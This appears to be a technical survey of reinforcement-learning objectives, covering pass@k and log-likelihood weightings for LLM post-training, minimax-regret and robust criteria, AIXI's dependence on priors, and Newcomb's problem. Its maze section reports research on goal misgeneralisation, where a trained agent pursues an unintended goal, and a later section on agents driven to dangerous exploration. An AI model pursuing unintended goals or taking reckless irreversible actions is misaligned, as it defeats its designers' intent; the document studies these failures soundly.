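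Algorithm designers usually justify such normalisations as ways of reducing noise. Davis and Recht show that they also change the objective. The slope of h is the weight that a small improvement on a problem receives:

| Chance of success p | REINFORCE | GRPO | log p | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 10 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 0.004 |

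GRPO gives extra weight to hard problems and the same extra weight to easy ones, because the weight depends only on how far p is from one half. Under log p, the same increase in p counts about 90 times as much on a problem the model solves 1% of the time as on one it solves 90% of the time.

### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose model A solves one problem with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, while model B solves both with probability 0.45.

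| Criterion | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of p | **0.50** | 0.45 |
| Average of 2 · arcsin √p | **1.57** | 1.47 |
| Average of log p | −1.20 | **−0.80** |
| Pass@4 | 0.67 | **0.91** |

Model A is better for a user who sees a single answer to a random problem. If a checker can pick out a correct answer from four, model B is much better, because A rarely solves its weak problem and gains almost nothing from more attempts at its strong one. The log average ranks models by their chance of solving every problem at the first attempt, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities. That chance is 9% for A and 20% for B.

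Raising the reward for a correct answer on the harder problem from 1 to 1.3 would also put B slightly ahead. But no fixed rewards reproduce the whole pass@4 ranking. Suppose model C has A's probabilities swapped, 0.1 and 0.9. A model that tosses a coin before each attempt to answer like either A or C solves each problem half the time. Its pass@4 is 0.94, far above the 0.67 of A and C, so the independence check fails again.

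A reward can still produce the best policy for pass@k, as it could for CVaR. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, prove this for training with a KL penalty. The designer multiplies the reward for a correct answer by k(1 − p∗)ᵏ⁻¹, where p∗ is the chance of success under the optimal policy. If p₀ is the starting model's chance of success and β the strength of the penalty, p∗ is the solution of

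k(1 − p∗)ᵏ⁻¹ = β · log[ p∗(1 − p₀) / (p₀(1 − p∗)) ]

The left side is the rate at which pass@k rises with the chance of success, and the right side is the rate at which the penalty rises. Suppose β = 0.5 and the starting model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 1% of the time. The optimal policy for ordinary reward raises these chances to 98.5% and 7%. The optimal policy for pass@4 leaves the easy problem at about 90% and raises the hard one to 24%. Ordinary training would give the pass@4 result if the designer multiplied the reward by 0.004 on the easy problem and by 1.7 on the hard one.

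Before training, the designer has to estimate p₀ for every problem by sampling answers from the starting model. Training then needs only one new answer per problem at each step. Matrenok and colleagues used this method to train two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on the MATH problems and tested them on AIME 2026, a harder competition. Training for k above 1 usually improved pass@1 less than training for k = 1, but gave better results once the test allowed enough attempts. On the hardest MATH problems, the method matched a specialised pass@k algorithm that needs at least k new answers per problem.

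### When solving hard problems harms easy ones

Training on pass@k can lower pass@1, even though both rise with p for each problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) explains that all problems share the same parameters, so a step that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another.

Suppose a step raises model A's chance on its weak problem from 0.10 to 0.12 and lowers its chance on the strong one from 0.90 to 0.87. Average pass@1 falls by half a percentage point, but average pass@4 rises by about 2.8 points because four attempts almost always solve the strong problem anyway. Training on pass@4 would therefore take a step that training on pass@1 would reject. Barakat and colleagues prove that the pass@1 and pass@k gradients conflict when the problems that pass@k weights heavily interfere with the rest, and they illustrate the effect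 on mathematics and coding tasks.

They also argue that pass@1 matters in practice even when a system can retry, because attempts take time and money and many questions have no reliable checker. In the example above, a user without a checker is slightly worse off after the step.

### The logarithm as a mixture of pass@k

Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, connect the log average with pass@k through the series

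log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each power (1 − p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail, or 1 − pass@k. Taking gradients removes the constants and leaves

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ · ∇pass@2 + ⅓ · ∇pass@3 + …

Expected reward keeps only the first term. Tajwar and colleagues call it a first-order approximation to maximum likelihood, the standard statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. Their method, MaxRL, keeps the first N terms, where N is the number of answers the model samples for each problem.

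To do this, the algorithm adds up ∇log π(y) over the correct answers and divides by the number of correct answers instead of by N. If at least one answer is correct, the expected result is ∇log p, by the derivation above. If none is, the result is zero. At least one is correct with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the expected step is

[1 − (1 − p)ᴺ] · ∇log p = ([1 − (1 − p)ᴺ]/p) · ∇p

The fraction in front of ∇p equals 1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the combined weight of the first N terms of the series. Davis and Recht found the same function for rejection sampling with a fixed number of answers. Sampling more answers makes the estimate less noisy in both REINFORCE and MaxRL, but in MaxRL it also moves the objective closer to log p.

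With 16 answers per problem, the objective is still far from log p on hard problems. In practice, Tajwar and colleagues subtract the average reward and skip problems without a correct answer, which removes one more term from the series. For a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, the step is then only 14% as large as log p requires. *SERA* (2026) addresses this by sampling more answers for harder problems and fewer for easier ones, keeping the total the same.

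The truncated objective is easier to interpret than the infinite series. With about 16 terms, pass@1 has 30% of the total weight, and the terms for larger k share the rest. This would suit a developer who doesn't know how often users will retry. In the full series, the weights 1, ½, ⅓ and so on add up to infinity, so any finite range of k has a negligible share of the total.

### Results with MaxRL

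Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification with the ImageNet dataset, where one can maximise the likelihood directly. They gave a network a reward of 1 for naming the right category. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely followed ordinary likelihood training. REINFORCE made almost no progress, because the untrained network was rarely right and p · ∇log p is tiny when p is tiny.

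They then trained a small network of about 3 million parameters on a million different mazes, sampling between 4 and 128 routes per maze. The comparison included RLOO, a version of REINFORCE that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward and so maximises p. At every number of test attempts, MaxRL with 4 routes per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

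A third test trained SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million parameters, on the same grade-school problems from GSM8K for up to 50 rounds. GRPO and RLOO reached their best pass@1 after about 10 rounds. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook them after about 30 rounds and reached a higher peak. Only MaxRL consistently stayed above the base model on pass@k.

The largest experiments trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, sampling 16 answers per problem at each step. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's pass@1 was similar to or better than GRPO's. Its pass@k was higher than that of both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. With a perfect checker, GRPO needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples as MaxRL.

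Needing fewer samples helps little without such a checker. The models are also small. In early runs for *ANCORA* (2026), a method in which a model generates its own training questions, dividing by the mean reward, as MaxRL does, gave about the same final performance as dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does. Those runs weren't a controlled comparison, so they are weaker evidence than the MaxRL experiments.

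### Is likelihood the principled objective?

A language model and a checker together define a probability of success for every problem. In ordinary classification, researchers would normally maximise the logarithm of that probability. Tajwar and colleagues go further than claiming that MaxRL works well. They argue that researchers use reinforcement learning here only because they can't differentiate through sampling an answer, not because expected reward is a better goal.

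Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to p itself. For a single problem, every increasing h gives the same optimum. This also holds across many problems if the model is expressive enough to solve all of them, because the average of h(p) is then highest when every p is 1. They compare the dispute to choosing between two standard loss functions in classification, where each works better on some tasks and neither has "magical properties".

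This argument is correct about the optimum, but it doesn't help anyone choose between models A and B. A model that is too small, or that stops training before it has solved everything, will do better on some problems than others, and h determines which. Davis and Recht acknowledge that h may affect how training proceeds and that its effect is hard to predict when there are many problems. The MaxRL results are compatible with their position. They are evidence that log p is a good training signal for these models, but not that it is the right measure of a finished model.

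Davis and Recht note that the log average can be naturally interpreted as a likelihood only if each problem has a single correct answer. A mathematics problem with a numerical answer meets this condition if all chains of reasoning that end in the right number count as the same answer. Mazes with several valid routes and programming tasks that many different programs can solve do not meet it.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) raise another objection in *CurveRL*. The classical guarantees for maximum likelihood assume data from a fixed source, but in this kind of training the model generates its own data, which change as it learns. They conclude that the best weights for the problems depend on the utility the designer chooses. Their objection seems too strong when the list of problems and reference answers is fixed, because the model's samples then serve only to estimate a gradient. Even then,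 the guarantees don't help much. They are roughly that an adequate model, given enough data, approaches the true distribution of answers. For a mathematics problem, that distribution puts probability 1 on the correct answer, which is also the optimum for every other h.

The logarithm is also sensitive to wrong reference answers. If the model never produces a problem's wrong reference answer, p is 0 and log p is minus infinity, so a model that solves every other problem gets the same score as one that solves none. Truncating the series prevents this by limiting each problem's weight to the number of terms, but the hardest problems still get the most weight, including those that are hard only because of a mistake.

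### Log-probability as a reward

When each problem has a reference answer, a designer can also put the logarithm into the reward. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) let the model write its reasoning and then reward it with the log-probability it assigns to the reference answer. The model therefore doesn't have to produce an answer during training. Like the KL penalty, this reward depends on the model's own probabilities, so it isn't an ordinary reward.

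The expected log-probability also differs from log p. If two equally likely chains of reasoning lead to the reference answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, p is 0.5 and log p is −0.69, but the expected log-probability is −1.20, the mean of log 0.9 and log 0.1. The average of logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, so this reward penalises unreliable reasoning more heavily than log p does.

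Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared several such rewards on two collections of mathematics problems and on two tasks with long answers that no program can check. On the mathematics problems, log-probability did at least as well as the usual 0-or-1 reward. On the long answers, the 0-or-1 reward and the plain probability failed because the chance of reproducing a long text exactly is practically zero. Only log-probability worked on all four, but on the long answers it did no better than ordinary training on the reference texts without reasoning, and the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing.

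### Weights that change during training

Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let Gains FADE*, compared many of these weightings on larger models, with 7 to 35 billion parameters. They point out that developers train on these mathematics and coding problems in the hope that the model will learn ways of reasoning that transfer to new tasks, not because the problems matter in themselves. The training did transfer in their software engineering experiments, where average pass@1 rose from 44% to 77% on tasks outside the training set and from 44% to 74% on the training tasks. If most of the benefit comes from transfer, maximising the average of h(p) over the training problems is a means of improving performance on new tasks, and the choice of h should rest largely on experiment.

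Decugis and colleagues measured how quickly the remaining failures on the unseen software tasks disappear as the number of attempts grows. Each doubling of the attempts removed about 24% of the remaining failures for the base model, 23% after training with MaxRL, and 21% after training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation and therefore maximises p. Dr. GRPO produced the largest general improvement, but it helped easier problems more than harder ones.

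Giving more weight to hard problems isn't always better. A problem that the model solves once in 100 attempts provides very few correct answers to learn from, and the problems still unsolved late in training are often faulty or too hard for the model. On a programming benchmark, the weightings with the best pass@100 concentrated on problems that the model solved between 25% and 40% of the time.

Decugis and colleagues conclude that no fixed weighting is right throughout training. Their algorithm, FADE, concentrates on problems whose success rate is close to the model's current average, so it starts with harder problems and moves to easier ones as the model improves. It also gives failed answers more weight when the model's outputs become too uniform. On the programming benchmark, FADE did better than the best fixed weightings at every number of attempts they tested. It has no single h of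 the kind Davis and Recht describe, because the function it maximises changes as the model learns.

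## An agent that does not know which environment it is in

An agent may have to act without knowing which of several environments it is in. Suppose a designer must choose a policy for a robot without knowing which of two buildings it will work in. The table gives the expected return of three policies in each building and three ways to score them.

| Policy | Building 1 | Building 2 | Mean, equal weights | Worst case | Largest regret |
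|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **5** | 0 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** | 6 |
| C | 7 | 2 | 4.5 | 2 | **3** |

Regret is how much less a policy earns in an environment than the best policy for that environment. The best return is 10 in building 1 and 4 in building 2, so C's regret is 3 in the first building and 2 in the second.

### Averages, worst cases and regret

The Bayesian criterion gives each environment a probability and maximises the average return. The main objection is that the designer may have no basis for the probabilities. A has the highest average if building 1's probability is above 0.4, and B does if it is below. Even equal probabilities depend on how the designer counts environments. If building 2 has two possible floor plans and the designer lists them separately, building 1 gets a probability of 1/3 and B has the highest average.

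The designer could adjust the reward instead of the probabilities. Multiplying every reward in building 2 by 7/3 has the same effect on the ranking as changing the probabilities from equal to 30% and 70%. The designer needs to justify either adjustment.

The robust criterion ranks policies by their lowest return in any candidate environment. It needs no probabilities, but a single bad environment can determine the whole ranking. B would still rank first if A earned 10,000 in building 1. If the designer adds a third building without electricity, where every policy earns 0, all three policies tie.

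Under minimax regret, the designer picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The building without electricity makes no difference, because every policy has zero regret in it. The usual objection is that the ranking of two policies can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose a new policy D earns 0 in building 1 and 9 in building 2. The largest regrets are now 9 for A, 6 for B, 7 for C and 10 for D. The designer switches from C to B, although the only change is the addition of D, which they don't want.

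Minimising the average regret instead of the largest one is equivalent to the Bayesian criterion. The best attainable return in each building doesn't depend on which policy the designer picks, so the policy with the lowest average regret also has the highest average return. If the designer subtracts the best attainable return in each building from the reward, the robust criterion becomes minimax regret.

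But changing the reward cannot turn minimax regret into an expected return. In each building, C earns what a fair coin toss between A and B would earn on average, yet C's largest regret is smaller than A's or B's. Minimax regret therefore fails the independence check from the section on reward functions. The robust criterion can also fail this check, as the landlord's rule for two flats did.

### Robust MDPs

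A robust MDP applies the worst-case rule inside a single MDP. The designer gives a set of possible transition probabilities, and the agent maximises its return on the assumption that an opponent picks the worst ones. If the opponent can choose separately for each state and action, the Bellman equation needs only one change:

V(s) = the maximum over actions a of the minimum over P of [ r(s, a) + γ · (expected V of the next state under P) ]

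where P is any distribution over next states that the designer allows for that state and action.

In the workshop from the first section, suppose a service can fail and leave the machine worn, and the designer knows only that the probability of success is between 0.3 and 1. The robust agent plans for the worst case, 0.3. With γ = 0.9, a worn machine is then worth 19.5 if the agent keeps servicing it and 20 if the agent runs it without servicing, so the agent never orders a service. If services always work, this policy earns 30.7 from a good machine, while servicing the machine whenever it is worn would earn 40.8.

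A range from 0.4 to 1 would have led the agent to service the machine. The designer has to choose the limits of a range instead of a single probability, and the policy can be just as sensitive to those limits.

### A mouse that learns to go to the corner

Minimax regret can be applied in training by having a program search for environments in which the current policy has high regret. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used it against goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend.

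In one example, a simulated mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. The cheese is in the top left corner in nearly all the training mazes, so going to the corner earns almost as much reward as going to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of the mazes and returns lie between 0 and 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 of expected return. Training that stops within 0.01 of the maximum expected return could therefore produce this policy, which can lose almost all of the available return in mazes where the cheese is usually somewhere else.

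A policy whose largest regret in any maze is at most 0.01 cannot fail in this way, because its average regret over any collection of mazes is also at most 0.01.

The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can be best in every maze, unlike in the example of the two buildings. That policy has zero regret in every maze and maximises expected return, so it is optimal under both criteria. The criteria differ only in which imperfect policies qualify as nearly optimal. Getting the largest regret below 0.01 is also much harder than getting the average below 0.01, so the theorem assumes more successful training for minimax regret.

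Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared training on a fixed mix of mazes with two methods that use an adversary, a program that selects mazes with high regret. One method, PLR⊥, draws mazes from the same mix and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the mazes it keeps. They varied the share of training mazes with the cheese away from the corner from 0.001% to 10%, and also tested 0% and 100% for comparison.

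To calculate regret, the adversary needs the best possible return in a maze. One version used the highest return the mouse had achieved there, and another computed the exact value with a graph algorithm. After 200 million training steps, the researchers tested each policy on 256 mazes in which the cheese could be anywhere.

With the fixed mix, the mouse went to the wrong place unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had the cheese away from the corner. All the regret-based versions still worked at 1%, and ACCEL with exact regrets worked at every positive share tested, down to 1 maze in 100,000. A regret-based run took about twice as long on the same hardware, but extra training doesn't seem to explain the difference. In a second task, the mouse could learn to follow a dish instead of the cheese. When mazes that separated the two were very rare, 1.5 billion steps on the fixed mix did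 not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

ACCEL with estimated regrets did worse than the fixed mix in a third task, in which the mouse collects keys to open chests. Keys are scarce in training, so the mouse can learn to collect them for their own sake. The mouse rarely achieved a high return by chance in the unusual mazes, so the adversary underestimated the mouse's regret there. The regret-based methods also failed when no training maze had the cheese away from its usual place, unless ACCEL's edits could move the cheese.

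Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried the robust criterion, using an adversary that searched for mazes with low returns. In most settings, about 80% of the mazes it kept had the cheese walled off, compared with about 18% of ordinary training mazes. No policy can earn anything in such a maze, and agents trained this way failed to learn even the ordinary ones.

Minimax regret has a similar weakness, known as regret stagnation, when the agent can't tell which environment it is in. Some regret is then unavoidable. If the adversary keeps choosing the environments where this regret is largest, the agent has no incentive to improve in the others.

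### AIXI: all computable environments at once

The Bayesian criterion requires a list of candidate environments and a probability for each. Marcus Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, describes a choice meant to require no knowledge of the world. The list contains every environment a computer program can describe, including random ones, and simpler environments get more weight. The theoretical agent that maximises expected reward under these weights is called AIXI.

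At each step, the agent takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Let K(ν) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes environment ν on a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The weighted mixture of all the environments is

ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = the sum over environments ν of 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

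An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits longer gets about a thousandth of the weight. At step k, AIXI takes the first action in the plan that attains

max over aₖ, Σ over eₖ, …, max over aₘ, Σ over eₘ of (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(eₖ…eₘ | the history so far, aₖ…aₘ)

where m is the last step of its life. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses each action after seeing the percepts before it. (Versions with an unlimited life discount the rewards.) As the history grows, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each environment by the probability it gave to what happened, so programs that made wrong predictions drop out. An environment can respond to the agent's actions but not to its policy as such, a restriction that matters in Newcomb's problem.

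No computer can calculate K for every environment, so AIXI is only a theoretical standard. A policy's expected return under ξ is the weighted average of its expected returns in the separate environments, so AIXI applies the Bayesian criterion to a version of the opening table with infinitely many columns.

### When the prior stops mattering

Hutter proved that if some policy can get close to the best average reward in every environment on the list, given a long enough lifetime m, the Bayes-optimal policy does so too. The choice of weights then makes no difference to its long-run average reward.

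The proof uses regret. Let Δ be the weighted average regret of the policy that the condition guarantees. The Bayes-optimal policy has the lowest weighted average regret of all policies, so its own average is at most Δ. Its regret in the true environment μ enters this average with weight w(μ), and none of the other terms is negative. Therefore

regret in μ ≤ Δ / w(μ)

In the opening table, C has an average regret of 2.5 with equal weights, so the Bayesian choice, A, can have a regret of at most 5 in either building. Its actual regrets are 0 and 4. If Δ grows more slowly than the lifetime m, dividing both sides by m shows that the regret per step goes to zero. A bad prior makes w(μ) small, which slows this convergence but cannot prevent it.

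The condition holds for MDPs in which some policy keeps returning to every state. In a lifetime of m steps, a suitable policy acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps to estimate the transition probabilities, then acts optimally according to those estimates. If the lifetime is a million steps, it explores for about 10,000 of them, or 1% of the time. Its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most a constant times m^(−1/3).

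With discounting, the theorem holds for these MDPs if the agent looks further and further ahead as it gets older, for instance with a weight of 1/k² on the reward at step k. With the usual weights γᵏ, the agent looks equally far ahead at every age.

The condition fails for the list of all computable environments. In one of them, the agent gets a reward of 1 forever if it presses the left button first, and 0 forever if it presses the right button first. In another, the rewards are swapped. No policy can do well in both, so the theorem gives no guarantee for AIXI.

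### Priors that make AIXI misbehave

AIXI can be defined using any universal Turing machine, and the choice of machine determines which environments count as simple. The choice matters little for prediction, because switching machines changes the Kolmogorov complexity K, and therefore the bound on the number of wrong predictions, by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no such guarantee.

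The main example is the "dogmatic prior". It is built from any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and an environment ν that behaves like the mixture ξ as long as the agent follows that policy. Once the agent deviates, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new prior gives ν a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small positive number. (The weights may add up to less than 1.) Every computable environment still has some weight, because ξ includes them all.

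While the agent does nothing, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it sees, so Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their weights at 1 to ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a policy's value is its weighted average reward per step, the value of acting is at most ε/(1 + ε), because acting earns nothing under ν and at most 1 per step under ξ. With ε = 0.01, that is 0.0099. An agent that expects 0.02 from doing nothing will therefore keep doing nothing and never collect the evidence that would correct its prior, even if pressing a button would bring it a reward of 1 at every step.

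The same construction works for other policies. In a task with a reward for each correctly predicted bit, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, which is worse than guessing at random. A predictor would recover because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

Leike and Hutter's other example, the "indifference prior", makes every policy optimal for an agent that lives for m steps and has two actions. Their machine reads m extra bits at the start of each program, one for each step, and swaps the two actions at a step if its bit is 1. Each pattern of swaps has the same weight, so whatever the agent does, every sequence of actions is equally likely to reach the environment. All policies then have the same expected return, and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks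 ties.

These results also affect the measure of intelligence proposed by Shane Legg and Hutter, which is an agent's expected return over all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. AIXI has the highest score if it uses the same universal Turing machine as the measure. If the measure uses a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum.

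### Why every policy is Pareto optimal

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is at least as good in every environment and better in at least one. This definition needs no weights. In the opening table, A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, but a policy that earned 6 in building 1 and 1 in building 2 would not be, because C is better in both.

Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Such a policy would have a higher weighted average return than AIXI, which is impossible because AIXI maximises that average. But Leike and Hutter later showed that every policy is Pareto optimal when the list contains all computable environments.

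No policy Q can be at least as good as another policy P in every environment and better in one. If Q does better than P in some environment, the two must act differently after some history that both could produce. Another environment could replay this history and then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent's next action is the one P would take, and 0 forever otherwise. P earns more than Q there. This environment only has to store a finite history and a single action, so it is computable even if P is not.

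A policy that presses buttons at random is therefore as Pareto optimal as AIXI. Even for AIXI, Pareto optimality guarantees little about performance in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

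### Learning to act optimally in the end

Another way to avoid depending on the prior is to require only that the agent eventually does well in every environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions. Both use the gap, at each step, between the best value any policy could achieve from that point on and the value of the agent's own policy. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on the list, this gap goes to zero, and weakly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment on the list, the gap's average over time goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, as long as they become rare enough.

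Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI isn't even weakly optimal, because in some environments it eventually stops exploring. Lattimore and Hutter then showed that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, whatever computable discounting is used. Suppose "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" for long stretches, since each one lowers its value. Let T be a time after which there are no more such stretches.

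Now take an environment that is identical except that choosing "down" enough times in a row after T makes "down" give a reward of 1 from then on. The agent never finds this out. Its value stays at 1/2 or below, while a policy that switched to "down" would have a value of at least 3/4.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) gets around this proof with an agent that explores at random and has a bounded horizon. The probability of exploring goes to zero, so the agent's expected value approaches the best possible. But there is no time T after which long stretches of "down" are ruled out.

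Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, however it got there. An agent that has fallen into a state where every future reward is zero counts as optimal, because no other policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge this problem and consider it unavoidable for agents that learn in environments where mistakes can be irreversible.

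### Why exploration can be fatal

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that asymptotic optimality more or less guarantees disasters. The proof assumes that the agent's value never approaches the maximum. Approaching it would require near-perfect rewards for the rest of the agent's life. Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, incapacitated.

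The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything. Suppose a situation keeps recurring, and the agent tries some behaviour in it n times and then never again. Another computable environment is identical until the next attempt, which would bring the maximum reward forever. The agent has to approach optimality in that environment too, and it can't tell the two apart from what it has seen, so it can't stop after n attempts for any n.

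If an agent keeps trying something that has at least a 1% chance of destroying it each time, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is at most 0.7%, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. A slightly weaker version of the theorem holds for weakly optimal agents. Leike and Hutter had already noted that BayesExp, a weakly optimal agent, must take actions that are very likely, according to its own beliefs, to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

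One author recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing a great deal. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out.

A Bayesian agent can decide that such an experiment isn't worth it. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 1/2. A second action pays 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards, and the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that this time never comes. It gives a probability of 1/4 to the second action working from the start, and smaller ones to later times. With γ = 0.9, trying the second action once at the beginning has a value of at least

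0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will ever work falls to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent gives up on it for good. If the action starts to pay at step 200, the agent loses half of its possible reward from then on and isn't asymptotically optimal. But its decision was reasonable given its beliefs, and in a dangerous environment the same reasoning could keep it alive.

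### What is left of optimality

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, dependent on the choice of machine. Once the prior, the list of environments and the reward are fixed, "optimal" is still exactly defined as having the highest average return under that prior. But almost any behaviour is close to optimal for some prior, so we can predict very little about what an agent will do from the word alone.

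One reply is that the bad priors come from unnatural machines. A theorist could require that the chosen machine and a standard one can each run the other's programs with only a short translator. This excludes the indifference prior when m is large, because its machine needs m extra bits to run ordinary programs. It is less effective against the dogmatic prior, whose machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs when ε = 0.01. The translator in the other direction can also be fairly short if the policy is as simple as "do nothing". Someone must also choose the standard machine. Markus Müller tried to define natural machines without a standard, using the probability that one machine simulates another, but found that the distribution he was looking for doesn't exist.

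Another reply is to add exploration, so that the prior eventually stops mattering. Thompson sampling, for example, samples an environment from the agent's current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment for a while, and then samples again. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this is asymptotically optimal, and that its regret per step also goes to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes. This is a strong defence in recoverable environments, but in others Thompson sampling leads to the same fatal experiments as any asymptotically optimal method.

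Lattimore and Hutter also question how much the counterexamples matter. An environment built to defeat a particular computable policy is roughly as complex as the policy itself, and the world is not generally adversarial, except perhaps where it contains other learning agents. They add that people usually care more about performance in the near future than in the limit. That is a reason not to rely on asymptotic results, but it also makes the prior more important, because an agent depends on its prior most when it has seen little.

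A designer could also put existing knowledge into the prior instead of looking for a neutral one. The engineers of a self-driving car know a great deal about roads before its first trip, and the car shouldn't have to learn from experience that cliffs are dangerous. Where mistakes are irreversible, an agent needs some knowledge of this kind from the start.

Cohen and colleagues get this information from a mentor, who might be a human expert. Their agent, Mentee, never explores on its own, but lets the mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough from exploring. Otherwise, it maximises expected reward according to its beliefs. They prove that in the long run Mentee does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking for help goes to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and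 the existing asymptotically optimal agents. The guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality because a cautious mentor may never discover the best policy. Mentee's exploration is also only as safe as the mentor's choices.

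## Newcomb's problem and the absent-minded driver: averaging over policies or over actions

The environments in the earlier sections react to an agent's actions but not directly to its policy. In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, the outcome also depends on a prediction of what the agent will do. The agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both the opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a reliable predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and left it empty otherwise. The agent knows these rules but not the prediction.

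*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) restates two arguments from Nozick that both seem valid. The first is that an agent that takes both boxes will probably find the opaque one empty, because the predictor will have foreseen the choice, so the agent should take only the opaque box. The second is that the million dollars is already in the opaque box or it isn't, and in either case taking both boxes brings $1,000 more, so the agent should take both.

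### What the predictor knows

Suppose an agent faces the boxes again and again and one-boxes with probability p each time. The predictor knows p but can't foresee how the agent's random choice will turn out. It draws an action from the agent's policy and fills the opaque box if that action is one-boxing. The box is then full with probability p whatever the agent goes on to do, so the actions have these average rewards:

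one-boxing: 1,000,000p

two-boxing: 1,000,000p + 1,000

The average reward of the whole policy is

p · 1,000,000p + (1 − p) · (1,000,000p + 1,000) = 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

Expected reward is highest at p = 1, where the agent earns 1,000,000 per round, compared with 1,000 at p = 0. Yet for any fixed p, two-boxing earns 1,000 more than one-boxing. An agent with p = 0.9 that averaged its rewards separately for each action would find 900,000 for one-boxing and 901,000 for two-boxing.

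Now suppose the predictor foresees the action itself and is right 99% of the time, even when the agent decides by tossing a coin. One-boxing then earns 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 on average, and two-boxing earns 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. An agent that repeats whatever brought high rewards in the past will learn to one-box. *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* (Oesterheld, 2018) shows that this rule produces the choices of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by the outcome one should expect on learning that the agent took it.

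Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) note in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that an ordinary MDP can describe a predictor that foresees the action, so the usual theory applies. They think it is more realistic for AI to assume that the predictor knows only the policy, because a program can draw pseudo-random numbers, while anyone who has its source code may be able to work out the probability of each action.

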